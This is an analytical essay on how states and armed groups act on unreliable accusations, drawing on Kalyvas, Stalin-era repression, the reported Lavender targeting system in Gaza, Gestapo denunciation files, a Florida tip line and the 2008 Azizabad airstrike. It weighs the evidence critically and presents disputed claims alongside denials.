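An Italian partisan in the Second World War explained why his side killed suspected spies on very little evidence. He could not wait for proof of a betrayal, which would come only when the enemy arrested or killed one of his comrades, though he knew he risked condemning innocent people. Kalyvas, who quotes him, also cites an order from US commanders in the Philippines around 1900 that let officers lock up anyone they strongly suspected of helping the insurgents, even without the evidence to convict them.

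Neither the partisan nor the commanders claimed their information was good. They acted as if leaving an enemy free would harm them more than jailing or killing an innocent man. An authority that reasons this way has less need for AI to detect lies, and it may accept an AI system it knows is often wrong.

### How sure an authority has to be

A short calculation gives the amount of evidence such an authority needs. Suppose that punishing a real enemy is worth B to it, punishing an innocent person costs it C, and leaving a suspect alone counts as zero. If p is the probability that the suspect is guilty, punishing him brings an average gain of pB and an average loss of (1 − p)C. The authority comes out ahead when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

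p > C/(B + C)

With B = 9 and C = 1, the threshold is 10 percent. If the authority punishes ten suspects who are each 10 percent likely to be guilty, it punishes on average one enemy, for a gain of 9, and nine innocent people, for a loss of 1 each, so it breaks even. If the probability is any higher, it gains by punishing all ten. The Vietnamese insurgents' slogan that mistaken killings were better than mistaken releases implies only that B is larger than C, which puts the threshold below 50 percent.

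C is the authority's loss, which may be tiny compared with the victim's. A dictator who shoots an innocent farmer loses a taxpayer, though he loses more if the farmer's sons then take up arms.

Even a ruthless authority needs some accuracy. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, only about one in a thousand of the people flagged was a real threat, so punishing them all would be worthwhile only if B were about a thousand times C. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 10,000 would raise the share of real threats to about 9 percent, just short of the threshold in the example above. That would still be far too inaccurate for a court, but it would be accurate enough for a dictator who valued catching enemies slightly more than that example assumes.

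The authority also has to know roughly how bad its information is. Suppose a ruler with B = 9 and C = 1 believes that a fifth of the accusations he receives are true. He expects to gain 1 for each person he punishes. If only one accusation in fifty is true, he loses 0.8 per punishment on average, by his own accounting, and he may never find out, because the people he executes can no longer prove their innocence. An authority can therefore tolerate many false tips more easily than a wrong estimate of how many are false.

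### Stalin's terror as a calculation

Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, apply similar reasoning to the Soviet Union. In their model, a rational dictator with poor information about his enemies will knowingly kill and imprison many people who are not enemies, because he can't tell them apart. An earlier version, *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2007), explains the motive. A democratic politician chooses policies to suit the voters, whereas a dictator can try to stay in power by getting rid of citizens on a large scale.

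They compared the model with the main features of Stalin's three major campaigns of repression, using secret police archives that had since become available. The model fits the regime's use of plan "limits" especially well. VoxEU's *The dictator’s approach to electoral patterns*, a column about the same research, explains that the regime judged its secret police on whether they fulfilled these limits, much as it judged factory managers on economic plans. A ruler who decides how many people to remove before anyone has identified them must expect to remove many of the wrong ones.

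But plan targets also gave policemen their own reason to arrest innocent people, because a harmless clerk counted towards the total as much as a conspirator. The arrests would look much the same in the archives whether Stalin had accepted those errors in advance or his police had made them to please him. He may also have believed many of the accusations. Matching a model to the broad outline of three campaigns under one regime can't rule these explanations out, so the study makes deliberate acceptance of error plausible without proving it.

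Soviet leaders also sometimes objected when the police punished the wrong people. In a 1919 letter that Kalyvas cites, Lenin attacked the secret police in Ekaterinoslav as criminals who executed everyone they disliked and extorted bribes from others.

In the model, the dictator kills innocent people because he can't identify his enemies. Software that could identify them would be useful to him, though he can rule without it by killing more people.

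### How wrong victims can still deter

Kalyvas argues that killing an innocent person can help an authority, because the neighbours may believe he was guilty and take his death as a warning. The calculation so far has instead counted every innocent victim as a loss to the authority.

Kalyvas's best evidence comes from Ireland. The historian Peter Hart searched British police archives and found that very few of the people the Irish Republican Army (IRA) killed as informers between 1916 and 1923 had informed. The IRA never suspected or punished most of the real informers. A British intelligence report of 1921 concluded that all but one of the victims had told the authorities nothing, yet judged the IRA's campaign against informers highly effective. Kalyvas finds similar descriptions of the Phoenix programme, a US-backed campaign against the Vietcong's civilian organisation, which writers have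 called both inaccurate and very effective. The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, may be another example, since it inspired fear while relying on many denunciations made for private reasons.

According to Kalyvas, people will believe that an armed group chooses its victims with reasonable accuracy under three conditions:

1. **The group has local agents.** Their presence suggests that it can find out who did what, even if they are not very good at it. The Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency in Peru, boasted that the party had "a thousand eyes and a thousand ears."
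2. **It avoids blatant mistakes.** Local agents can stop it from killing people whom everybody knows to be innocent or loyal.
3. **Helping the other side is a secret activity.** The neighbours then can't tell whether a victim had done it. An Algerian recalled the reasoning when the FLN, the nationalist movement fighting French rule, killed someone nobody had suspected: he must have been a traitor, since the FLN had executed him.

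The victim's family will usually know that the victim was innocent. Kalyvas notes that families are often too afraid to say so, and that other people discount what they say because they would defend a guilty relative too.

In a footnote he draws the cynical conclusion that an armed group would do best to choose victims at random while appearing to choose them carefully. He thinks this is hard in practice because a convincing appearance requires an expensive organisation, which will also catch some real enemies. AI might make the appearance cheaper. A camera on every corner could satisfy the first condition just as well as a network of agents could, at least until people noticed how little the authority did with the footage.

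The second condition is harder for software to meet. When Israeli forces arrested the Palestinian labourer over his "Good morning!" post, anyone who could read Arabic could see the mistake, as a local informer would have. An authority that replaces its agents with software loses people who could warn it that a particular arrest would make it look foolish.

The Irish evidence leaves some doubt about how well killing the wrong people deters informing. If most real informers escaped punishment, the killings had not stopped everyone from informing, and nobody can count the people who would have informed but stayed silent out of fear. Kalyvas found the same pattern in Greece, where people were killed by mistake and their deaths still deterred others. But his evidence there is what people said about their fear, which is weaker than a comparison of villages with and without such killings.

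### What a rival can offer

If people stop believing that the authority knows whom it is punishing, they have less reason to obey. Kalyvas thinks random violence may still work for a dictator, because people who have nowhere to turn can become completely passive. He cites Greek psychiatrists who studied Athens under German occupation. After someone had killed a German soldier, patrols sometimes shot the first fifty people they met in a street. The psychiatrists found that the daily expectation of some unknown misfortune paralysed most people.

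In a civil war, people who fear one side can try to escape it by joining the other. A German report from the occupied Soviet Union summarised an ordinary citizen's reasoning. The Soviets would shoot him as a collaborator if they came back, and the Germans would probably shoot him sooner or later if they didn't, so joining the partisans gave him the best chance of surviving.

Joining the resistance in occupied Poland could be safer than staying out of it. Its members often had better identity papers than other people and had rehearsed answers to the questions police usually asked. If the Germans caught them in a roundup, their organisation tried to get them out in time or gave their families money for bribes. People who had done nothing took fewer precautions because many of them expected the Germans to hold them for only a few days, and they often died as a result.

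False denunciations can have the same effect. A village chief in Vietnam said corrupt officials would arrest people on false accusations and torture them until they confessed, and that many villagers therefore joined the Vietcong without liking them. A rival raises C in the earlier calculation because each wrong victim may produce several recruits. If C rises from 1 to 9 while B stays at 9, the threshold rises from 10 to 50 percent. The authority then needs much better information in contested areas, where Kalyvas expects people to be most afraid to talk.

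Kalyvas states as a formal proposition that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive in civil war, and immediately adds that this "is a conjecture". He points out that researchers lacked controlled comparisons of places with and without such violence, and did not know how many people would have joined the rebels anyway. He thinks the anecdotal evidence strongly supports the proposition, but he also cites a few detailed studies in which indiscriminate violence worked better than most people assumed.

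Some contrary evidence came from a Vietcong organiser, who said his movement was strongest in villages the government had not shelled and grew weaker where shelling was frequent. His colleagues needed quiet to spread propaganda, including about government brutality. David Elliott, the historian who recorded this, concluded that shelling helped the Vietcong only when there was little of it. Kalyvas presumes this was because the Vietcong could not protect people from heavy shelling, which would fit his theory that violence backfires only if a rival can keep people safe. Rex Douglass's later argument that such threats could make Vietnamese civilians talk also counts against a simple version of the conjecture.

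Kalyvas (2004), in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, argues that armies often use indiscriminate violence, despite its tendency to backfire, mainly because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence. An army can burn a village without finding out who in it fed the guerrillas. He expects indiscriminate violence to be most common where one side is far stronger than the other, and where resources and information are scarce. Most armed groups eventually switch to selective violence. Software that produces names with little effort might speed up the switch, but if many of the names are wrong, an army that works from a list will still attack many of the wrong people.

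### Lavender and its reported error rate

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had used a system called Lavender to produce such a list during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the summary of his article in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), they said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad in the first weeks of the war.

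The officers also said that the army knew many of these people were not members. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the article's claim that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, only to confirm that the target was male, despite an error rate of about 10 percent. Ynetnews reported that this figure came from an intelligence unit that checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and put its accuracy at 90 percent, after which the army approved extensive use. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong.

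The IDF rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*, saying that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom the army could attack. It also said that its directives required analysts to check each target independently.

More testimony has appeared since, much of it through the same journalist. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary with 24 anonymous Israeli witnesses. The film builds on reporting from 2023 to 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the witnesses discuss different subjects, so their number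 does little to corroborate any single claim. Abraham says the filmmakers verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they described.

JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* reports that the army replied in detail on 1 October, saying that AI had never independently selected targets and that Lavender was a database that "assists intelligence analysts". Both sides therefore accept that Lavender exists and that analysts used it, but they disagree about what it did and how carefully people checked the results. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded in 2024 that outsiders could not fully judge the press claims without access to the army's systems. No independent audit has confirmed the 10 percent figure.

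A related claim, that the army accepted many civilian deaths in each strike, has broader support. A *New York Times* investigation in December 2024 drew on more than 100 soldiers and officials. TheWrap's *‘NAZA’ Claims About IDF Action in Gaza Deserve a Closer Look*, a column hostile to the film, summarises the investigation's findings. On 7 October 2023 the army raised the limit on civilians whom officers could put at risk in a pre-planned strike to 20. A month later it cut the limit to 10, and by late January 2024 almost every such strike needed special approval. The army denies that it had automatic casualty thresholds.

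If the 90 percent figure was right, the average name on the list was far above the 10 percent threshold in the earlier example. But an average can hide very weak cases. Suppose a system marks 10,000 people and is right about 99 percent of them. Officers who want more targets then lower the score needed to get onto the list and add 1,000 people, of whom only 5 percent are enemies. The system is still right about 90 percent of the whole list, although the last 1,000 people fall below even that ruthless threshold for punishment.

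Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who published a paper on Lavender in June 2026, think something like this happened. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they say Lavender gave everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Rehak says that when aircraft were still available after the initial strikes, the army lowered the score needed to make someone a target. They rely on press investigations and anonymous sources, so their account is not independent confirmation.

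A system like this could also be wrong without anyone having deceived it. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* recounts that Human Rights Watch found Israeli military publications describing methods that could link people to armed groups because those people often changed phones or addresses. Human Rights Watch cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully known. A family that has fled three times, borrowing phones along the way, may change phones and addresses as often as a militant avoiding surveillance.

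Even a perfectly accurate list might not have made the strikes look selective to people in Gaza. Israeli military officials estimate that the campaign killed two or three civilians for every operative, according to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026). A neighbour who sees a strike kill a militant along with his wife and children has little reason to think that staying out of Hamas will keep her own family safe.

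## How often denunciations were false or malicious in police records

A ruler who punishes people on weak evidence still needs a rough idea of how many accusations are true. Some of the best surviving records come from Nazi Germany's Gestapo, whose officers noted who had accused whom and often found out why. Historians can use these files to estimate how many accusers had private motives, but the files are much less useful for estimating how many lied.

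### The Düsseldorf files

About 70 percent of the Düsseldorf Gestapo's files on individuals have survived. Mann (1979), in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, took 825 cases from them, dating from 1933 to 1944, and recorded what first prompted the Gestapo to act.

| What started the case | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the public | 213 | 26% |
| Other control organisations | 139 | 17% |
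| The Gestapo's own observations and informers | 127 | 15% |
| Statements made under interrogation | 110 | 13% |
| Local and state authorities | 57 | 7% |
| Nazi organisations | 52 | 6% |
| Firms | 24 | 3% |
| Not recorded | 103 | 13% |

Mann thought reports from the public actually started at least a third of the cases. Many files open with the stock phrase "As has been learned here", which conceals the source, and he had to count these as the Gestapo's own observations. People could also mention a neighbour to somebody collecting for a Nazi charity, who told his superior, who wrote to the Gestapo. The file might then list only the party office as the source.

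He identified a private motive behind 80 of the 213 reports from the public (37 percent) and loyalty to the regime behind 50 (24 percent). He could not determine the motive behind the other 83, so the true private share could be anywhere from 37 to about 77 percent. Of the 80 privately motivated reports, 28 arose from quarrels between people in the same building and 15 from family rows. Another 18 concerned work, business or money.

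These motives come from police files, which can overstate personal malice because suspects under interrogation have good reason to say that their accusers hate them. The files can also understate it, since accusers who do hate the suspect have good reason to talk about politics instead.

Another problem is that Mann drew only some of his 825 cases at random, according to Ruckenbiel's *Soziale Kontrolle im NS-Regime* (2003). He picked others deliberately, sometimes by following one case to the next, and for some groups he took every file. The 26 percent figure from these cases may not hold for the whole archive, although later historians often treated it as if it did.

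Joshi (2002), in *Verhaltensmuster von Frauen im NS Alltag (1933-1945)*, went back to the Düsseldorf files to study women who denounced people. She argues that ordinary people took the power the state offered and used it against their own enemies. Her cases include battered, divorced and deserted wives who reported their husbands. A woman who told the police about her violent husband's jokes about Hitler had a private motive, so her denunciation counts as malicious, but it may also have been the only way she knew to get him out of the house. Joshi rejects the assumption that the denouncer was always the perpetrator and the person denounced always the victim.

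Wives complained to rulers about their husbands long before the Gestapo existed. Marszolek's *Das Denunzieren als eine üble Zeiterscheinung muß nachdrücklich bekämpft werden* begins with a coachman's wife who wrote to the French king in 1757. She said that her husband nearly beat her to death, had already put two wives in the ground and wanted to roast and eat the heart of the third. The beatings may well have been real, even if the claim about the heart was false.

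However, wives were not typical denouncers. In *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation*, Dörner (2001) studied reports under the "treachery" law, which made it a crime to criticise the regime. Women made about 16 percent of these reports in the city of Krefeld, 19 percent in Lower Franconia and 25 percent in the Palatinate.

### Why the files cannot show how many reports were false

Mann says most of the 80 privately motivated reports were knowingly false, but he doesn't count the false ones. If he is right, at least 41 of the 213 public reports, or 19 percent, were deliberately false. This is a minimum because he gives no estimate for the other 133, and it rests on his general impression of the files.

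His own examples show how hard it would be to do better. In May 1937 a lodger told the Gestapo that her landlords, who opposed the regime, had cut off her electricity during the May Day broadcast to spoil it for her. They had cut it off, but she had apparently made up the reason. After questioning the couple and five relatives and neighbours, the Gestapo learned that the landlords had also given her notice because they disapproved of how she lived. The vice squad had taken an interest in her too.

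Later that year a man gave a party official some caricatures, one of them of Hitler. He said that a former friend had drawn them in 1934 and was a half-Jew who constantly undermined the Third Reich. The friend, a painter who now ran a successful restaurant, at first doubted that the drawings were his. After twelve days in a Gestapo cell he admitted drawing them, but said he had done so before Hitler took power. The accuser was right that the painter had drawn them, but probably wrong about the date. He had been the lover of the painter's aunt. She had left him after he embezzled money, and had then testified against him in court.

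Both accusers took a real event and gave it a political meaning. A historian could reasonably count either report as true or false, depending on whether the historian gives more weight to the event or to the meaning the accuser gave it.

Other malicious reports gave the police accurate information. *Social Penetration and Police Action* (Mallmann 1997) describes a judge's wife in Frankfurt who was jealous of her husband's friendship with two Jewish girls. She asked the Gestapo to send them east so that he could no longer meet them. Neither the Gestapo nor the residents' registration office had recorded the girls as Jews, but after her tip the Gestapo deported them on the next transport. Dörner suggests that people who made true reports often had similar motives to those convicted of false accusation.

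The outcome of a case doesn't show whether the denunciation was false either. The Gestapo closed many cases because it could not prove anything. In 1940 it investigated a lathe operator for posing as a representative of the Nazi Party. He had taken his sister-in-law's side in a dispute with a neighbour and threatened to report the neighbour to the party, but the neighbour got him reported first. The Gestapo dropped the case because it could not establish exactly what had happened. A large share of Gestapo cases ended in a dismissal or a warning because they were trivial, according to *Denunziation im Dritten Reich* (2001), an article in the journal *Historical Social Research*. A man reported for telling a joke might really have told it, and the police might have decided that it wasn't worth a trial.

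A confession that police obtained by torture or threats doesn't reliably show that a denunciation was true, and neither does a conviction based on such a confession. Often no other evidence existed. If a wife said that her husband cursed Hitler over breakfast and he denied it, an archive can only preserve their two statements.

Even a careful count of "confirmed" denunciations would depend on who confirmed them. Stalin's secret police had targets to meet, which gave them a reason to confirm accusations whether or not they believed them. A high confirmation rate in their files would therefore be weak evidence that the accusations were true.

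### The dispute over a self-policing society

The Gestapo had far fewer officers than its reputation suggested. Mallmann calculates that Prussia had one Gestapo officer for every 25,000 people in 1935. The historian Robert Gellately concluded that the Gestapo could watch private life only because ordinary Germans helped. Lessmann (1991), in a review of *The Gestapo and German Society*, quotes him as saying that Nazi Germany developed "a kind of auto-policing".

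Gellately studied Gestapo files from Würzburg and Düsseldorf. In Würzburg, denunciations started 57 percent of the cases of "race defilement", the Nazi term for sexual relations between Jews and non-Jews. His figure of 26 percent for Düsseldorf comes from Mann's data, so it doesn't independently confirm Mann's result. Mallmann cites studies of four areas of Germany, in which private denunciations led to 55 to 80 percent of charges for race defilement, treachery, forbidden contact with foreigners and listening to foreign radio. One of these studies covered Lower Franconia, the region around Würzburg, so it overlaps with Gellately's evidence.

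*Denunziation im Dritten Reich* objects that such percentages depend heavily on the kind of offence. Only people in the offender's private circle could discover many offences, such as listening to the BBC in a bedroom, so nearly any such case that reached the police had to come from one of them. This would help explain why the share was so much higher for race defilement in Würzburg than for all cases in Düsseldorf.

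Mallmann's account of organised resistance also fits this explanation. He writes that denunciations were of little use against it, because people who printed illegal leaflets took care to hide what they were doing from their neighbours. The Gestapo relied on informers inside the underground groups instead, many of them prisoners who had agreed to work for it in return for their freedom. In 1937 Heinrich Müller, who later headed the Gestapo, said that the fight against communism would come to a standstill without informers.

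Dörner adds that the files contain only offences that somebody reported or detected. Suppose people in a town tell 1,000 forbidden jokes, listeners report ten of them, and the police overhear none. Every case in the archive would then begin with a denunciation, even though 99 percent of the jokes went unreported. A historian reading those ten files could easily conclude that the town was full of denouncers.

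The Gestapo recorded 17,168 reports under the treachery law in 1937. Mallmann cites this number as evidence of a widespread willingness to inform. But Germany had nearly 70 million people, so this was about one report for every 4,000, and Dörner argues that hundreds of thousands of punishable remarks went unreported. Some listeners kept quiet because they agreed with what they heard. Others feared that their neighbours would shun them, or that the police would go after the speaker's whole family. Dörner's reading seems better as an account of how most Germans behaved, because it includes the people who said nothing.

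Changes in the number of denunciations over time are also a poor guide to support for the regime. In Mann's cases, public reports increased from 1939, peaked in 1941 and fell rapidly from 1942. Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the regime's security police, had called on Germans in 1939 to form a "people's reporting service", and Mann thought the increase might show that the appeal had worked. But Mallmann says the regime dropped the plan the same year for fear of damaging national solidarity. The government had also just banned listening to foreign radio, which gave people something new to report. Reports later fell as Düsseldorf was losing nearly half its inhabitants, and in the regional studies Mallmann reviews, denunciations peaked in 1943 and 1944.

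According to Lessmann, Gellately argued that vaguely worded laws gave people cover for settling disputes over rent, jealousy or business, and that this helped the Gestapo whatever the accusers' motives. Gellately did not claim that denouncers supported the regime's aims. In *Denunciations and Nazi Germany* (1997), he wrote that the findings should make historians rethink what "willingness, consent, and support" mean in a modern dictatorship. The two sides therefore disagree more about who did the policing than about support for the regime. Dörner objects that a remark became dangerous only because the regime chose to punish it, and Lessmann notes that the Gestapo also used torture and violence on its own initiative.

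Dörner does accept that a minority of denouncers was enough to keep everybody on guard, because any group might include one. This agrees with the view that an authority can rule with false information.

### Screening tips before computers

Nazi leaders disliked private denunciations almost from the start. In 1934 the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, told the state governments to end the practice, calling it unworthy of the German people. Gestapo officers wrote furious notes in their files about wasted time. They and other authorities had several ways of catching false reports, but all of them took considerable effort.

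An officer could check a denunciation by questioning witnesses and comparing their statements, which could take days even when the accusation came to nothing. In 1941 the director of a metals research institute accused an engineer there of copying secret documents. The Gestapo discovered that both men claimed the patent rights to the engineer's invention, and it closed the case, but only after filling two volumes of more than 100 pages each.

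Cross-checking also fails when the accuser supplies the evidence. In July 1935 a caller told the Düsseldorf Gestapo that a building worker was hiding a communist leaflet. Officers searched the man's home, found the leaflet in the sofa and arrested him and his wife. The caller was the wife's lover, who had written the leaflet and hidden it there to get rid of her husband. The truth came out only because he had not expected the police to arrest her too, and he rang the next day to confess anonymously.

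The accused can explain a grudge only if he knows who reported him. The painter could tell the Gestapo that his former friend wanted revenge, and witnesses confirmed the background. Mann counted only seven anonymous reports among the 213, so officers usually knew who the accuser was. But telling the accused who reported him also exposes people who told the truth. Kalyvas expects fear of retaliation to keep people silent in contested villages, so naming accusers there could stop honest reports as well as false ones.

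**Appeals and second opinions.** A second office may notice what the first one missed or chose to ignore. The Gestapo passed the painter's case to the prosecutors even though it knew about the aunt. The prosecutor at the People's Court in Berlin, which tried treason cases, found too little evidence and sent it back. A Düsseldorf prosecutor then investigated the painter for insulting Hitler and eventually dropped that case too. When the engineer demanded that the Gestapo clear his name, it wrote to him that it had told various gentlemen the case was closed. Such reviews take time, which the accused may spend in prison, and they can't help anyone the authority has already shot.

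An authority can rotate its officers between districts before they make friends and enemies there. This might have made it harder for the police in Punjab to collude with false accusers. But a new officer doesn't know about local feuds. If two families have been fighting over a field for twenty years, that may be what he most needs to know when one of them reports the other.

**Punishing false accusers.** The lover who planted the leaflet went to prison for two and a half years. In September 1939 Heydrich ordered officers to sternly warn people who made unjustified or exaggerated reports for personal reasons, and to send malicious accusers to a concentration camp. Threats like this may deter liars, but they may also deter honest witnesses who can't prove what they heard, and they give a liar who regrets his accusation a reason not to admit it. The lover turned himself in only when he realised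 the police were about to identify him. Punishment was also uneven, since the Gestapo apparently took no action against the institute director.

In February 1941 Müller sent the Gestapo's regional offices an order about denunciations between relatives. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had issued it after a particularly blatant case. When one spouse denounced the other, officers had to examine the motive very closely, so that they did not jail an innocent person whose husband or wife wanted grounds for a divorce. That was sensible, but a spouse who wanted a divorce could still be telling the truth, for instance about a partner who listened to the BBC.

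Screening protected people, though often only after the Gestapo had frightened them. According to Mann, the Gestapo closed most of the obviously unpolitical cases, but it first arrested a quarter of the people denounced for private reasons and held them for three days on average. Others received a postcard telling them to come in at eight in the evening "to answer some questions". Mann concludes that false reports wasted the Gestapo's time but still helped the regime control people, because nobody could be sure how an interrogation would end.

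### A tip line in Florida

People still bring private quarrels to the authorities. In March 2025 the Florida Department of Law Enforcement opened an online tip line for reporting police agencies that failed to comply with the state's immigration laws. It was meant mainly for the agencies' staff, but anyone could use it. Suncoast Searchlight's *Florida residents use FDLE immigration tip line to report neighbors, acquaintances* (2026) describes the 17 tips from the first months. In many of them, people accused neighbours or acquaintances of being in the country illegally, often adding that the local police had done too little about it.

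Three tipsters seemed to have personal quarrels with the people they reported. Two others complained of loud parties, and one father objected to his son's school bus driver because he thought the man was foreign. Another tipster accused their wife of bigamy and immigration fraud and asked the state to consider deporting her.

Three out of 17 is 18 percent, but that is a very unreliable estimate of how common such tips are. Even for a random sample from a much larger collection, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 43 percent. These tips were not a random sample, and they came through a form designed for a different kind of complaint. The journalists also had to infer the quarrels from what people wrote, so they would have missed any tipster who hid a grudge well. The count also doesn't show how many of the allegations were true, and the department did not say whether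 it had investigated any of them.

A second Florida tip line, which the state's attorney general set up in September 2025 for threats of violent extremism, has produced far more material. Suncoast Searchlight requested those submissions too, and the attorney general's office wanted $7,281.08 for the more than 6,470 pages.

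## False tips and fabricated intelligence in war

Gestapo officers could spend days questioning neighbours to assess a denunciation. Soldiers who are told in the afternoon that a wanted man will be in a village that night have only a few hours to check the tip. A patrol sent to search his house may find that the tip was false, but an airstrike may kill the people who could have corrected it.

### The raid on Azizabad

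On the night of 21 August 2008, US and Afghan troops went to the village of Azizabad in western Afghanistan to capture or kill a Taliban commander called Mullah Sadeq. US aircraft fired on the village for about two hours, and UN investigators later concluded that some 90 civilians had died. Afghan officials said that a rival of the victims had tricked the Americans into attacking. The US Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (2010) gives the fullest public account of how the raid came about.

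The feud was largely about jobs. In 2007 the security company ArmorGroup needed guards for the US airbase at Shindand, near Azizabad, and recruited them through two local warlords, Timor Shah and Nadir Khan, whom its staff called Mr White and Mr Pink. In December 2007 their men fought a gun battle in the local bazaar. Village elders arranged a ceasefire, but as the two leaders walked towards each other, Mr Pink shot Mr White three times and killed him. A contractor's security manager said that killing a rival was a way to get a bigger share of the business.

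After Pink killed White, White's brother, Reza Khan, took over as the supplier of guards. A month later ArmorGroup dismissed Pink's men because they were reportedly passing him details of its movements, and Pink lost his share of the work to White's family. He was also said to have joined the Taliban. US troops nearby proposed him as a target in 2008, but the NATO-led command rejected the proposal for lack of reports from human sources.

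On the day of the raid, a US Army sergeant heard from two local informants he called Romeo and Juliet that Sadeq and other Taliban would meet that night at Reza Khan's house. He told the Marines, who said Sadeq was on the military's target list. A Marine officer then emailed a colleague, who replied that Reza Khan was Sadeq's uncle and that Sadeq was pressing him for help with some kind of deal. This matched what Romeo and Juliet had said some weeks before. The two informants returned in the afternoon with details of the meeting's security and phoned in the evening to say that Sadeq had arrived. Commanders then gave final approval.

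These checks established that Sadeq was wanted and had a reason to visit his uncle, but not that he would be there that night. The committee's redacted account may omit other checks, but every report in it that places Sadeq in the house came from or through Romeo and Juliet. Anyone who knew the family and wanted to harm it could have supplied the same true details.

People really were gathering in Azizabad, for the family's ceremony in memory of Timor Shah. It appeared to the committee that the reported Taliban meeting had been timed to coincide with it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Investigation into US Airstrikes in Azizabad, Shindand district, Afghanistan* (2009), the ceremony had drawn many civilians, some from outside the village. A drone overhead would have recorded men arriving at Reza Khan's house, as the informants had predicted, but the footage would not have shown that they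 were mourners.

An independent check between the informants' evening phone call and the final approval could have stopped the raid. It required a source who knew why people were coming to the village and had no connection with Romeo and Juliet. Human Rights Watch argues that consulting enough sources would have revealed the ceremony. ArmorGroup's staff were obvious people to ask, since they worked at the airbase next door, relied on Reza Khan for their guards and knew about the feud. But the Army's senior intelligence officer at the neighbouring base did not know that Reza Khan supplied guards to the company. Asking the staff would also have been risky, because one of the guards might have warned Reza Khan.

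The troops came under fire as they approached, and one American was wounded. Their team leader said he had met no resistance like it in seven months in Afghanistan. He called in a gunship, and a drone dropped a 500-pound bomb. The shooting must have seemed to confirm the tip, but Reza Khan's armed guards may have fired at whoever came towards the house in the dark, because a rival had killed Khan's brother eight months earlier.

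The investigations that followed disagreed about who had died:

| Who counted | Civilians killed | Fighters killed |
|---|---|---|
| US military, first statements | None, then 5 | 30 |
| US Army inquiry, August 2008 | 5 to 7 | 30 to 35 |
| US Central Command inquiry, October 2008 | 33 | 22 |
| UN mission | About 90, including 60 children | No figure |
| Afghan government | About 90 | None |

UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, based its figure on accounts from eyewitnesses and others, and residents gave its staff the victims' names and ages. Brigadier General Michael Callan, who led the Central Command inquiry, rejected the higher counts. Human Rights Watch objects that he assumed each grave held one body, whereas villagers and investigators described graves holding several. Callan also wrote that witnesses might have financial or political reasons to exaggerate. This concern is reasonable,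 but it applied equally to the two informants whose tips had sent the troops there.

Some of the dead may well have been insurgents. The troops found anti-tank mines, 4,000 rounds of machine-gun ammunition and sketches of what looked like the airfield. The committee also cites US military reporting that an Afghan military investigation linked most of the dead to the insurgency. But Human Rights Watch notes that at least five of the 15 weapons the troops confiscated were legally registered to ArmorGroup's contractors. The Americans had arrested five men as Taliban, three of them policemen, and later released all five without charge. Reza Khan died along with seven men who guarded US- or UN-funded projects. The sergeant had heard from a single source that Khan was working for the Americans while helping the Taliban, and he could have been doing both.

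Sadeq himself probably survived the strike. The US military said it had killed him, but according to Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan Investigate Any Newly Disclosed Civilian Casualty Incidents* (2010), leaked US documents mention a Taliban commander of that name in the region in each of the last three months of 2008.

In February 2009 an Afghan court in Herat convicted Pink of giving the false information that led to the raid and sentenced him to death. HeraldNet's *Feud, falsehoods inspired U.S. Afghan attack* reports that residents testified to seeing him with the raiders that night, and that the judges found he had knowingly lied. The Senate committee reports that the verdict was later overruled, but gives no reason. Callan had called the claim that a tribal feud caused the raid "disingenuous, without merit". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Central Command maintained its forces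 had acted on credible intelligence. But military sources told Human Rights Watch that the claim of misinformation was credible.

Nothing in the public record connects Romeo and Juliet to Pink. If Pink did accompany the raiders, that would show that he helped them, but not what he told them or whether he believed it. The feud could plausibly have led to the tip, but this is unproven. There is much stronger evidence of a failure to check the tip, and that failure would have been just as serious if Romeo and Juliet had been honest but mistaken.

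In December 2008, a NATO directive stressed the need for two corroborating intelligence sources. Human Rights Watch thought the same standard should have applied at Azizabad, but there were already two sources in that case, Romeo and Juliet. Requiring two sources helps only if someone also checks where each one got the information.

### Other ways onto a target list

Similar complaints in Afghanistan predated Azizabad. Colonel David Lamm, chief of staff to the top US commander there from 2003 to 2005, told the journalist Porter (2010) that when a tribal leader identified a group as Taliban, it often turned out to be a competing tribe. Lamm's commander also told his officers to avoid using local police as sources on the Taliban, because the police were too close to the local elite.

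American forces also relied on allied militias that had old enemies. In Khost province in 2005, US troops spent weeks hunting a car dealer named Hazrat Jamal over a bombing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sifting intelligence tips from vendettas in Afghanistan* reports that a neighbour suspected the information came from Jamal's opponents in a land dispute. Jamal was fighting the case in court against local officials, some of whom worked closely with the Americans. When a company of Marines caught up with him, they concluded that he was innocent and considered helping him settle the dispute.

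Many members of the local militia that supplied the Americans with intelligence had sided with the communists in the 1980s. A mullah who had fought against them said they were now using American troops to take revenge. The militia's commander denied it and said that five independent people confirmed every report before he passed it on. But if all five had fought on the same side in the earlier war, they could have shared the same enemies, and the Americans had no easy way to check.

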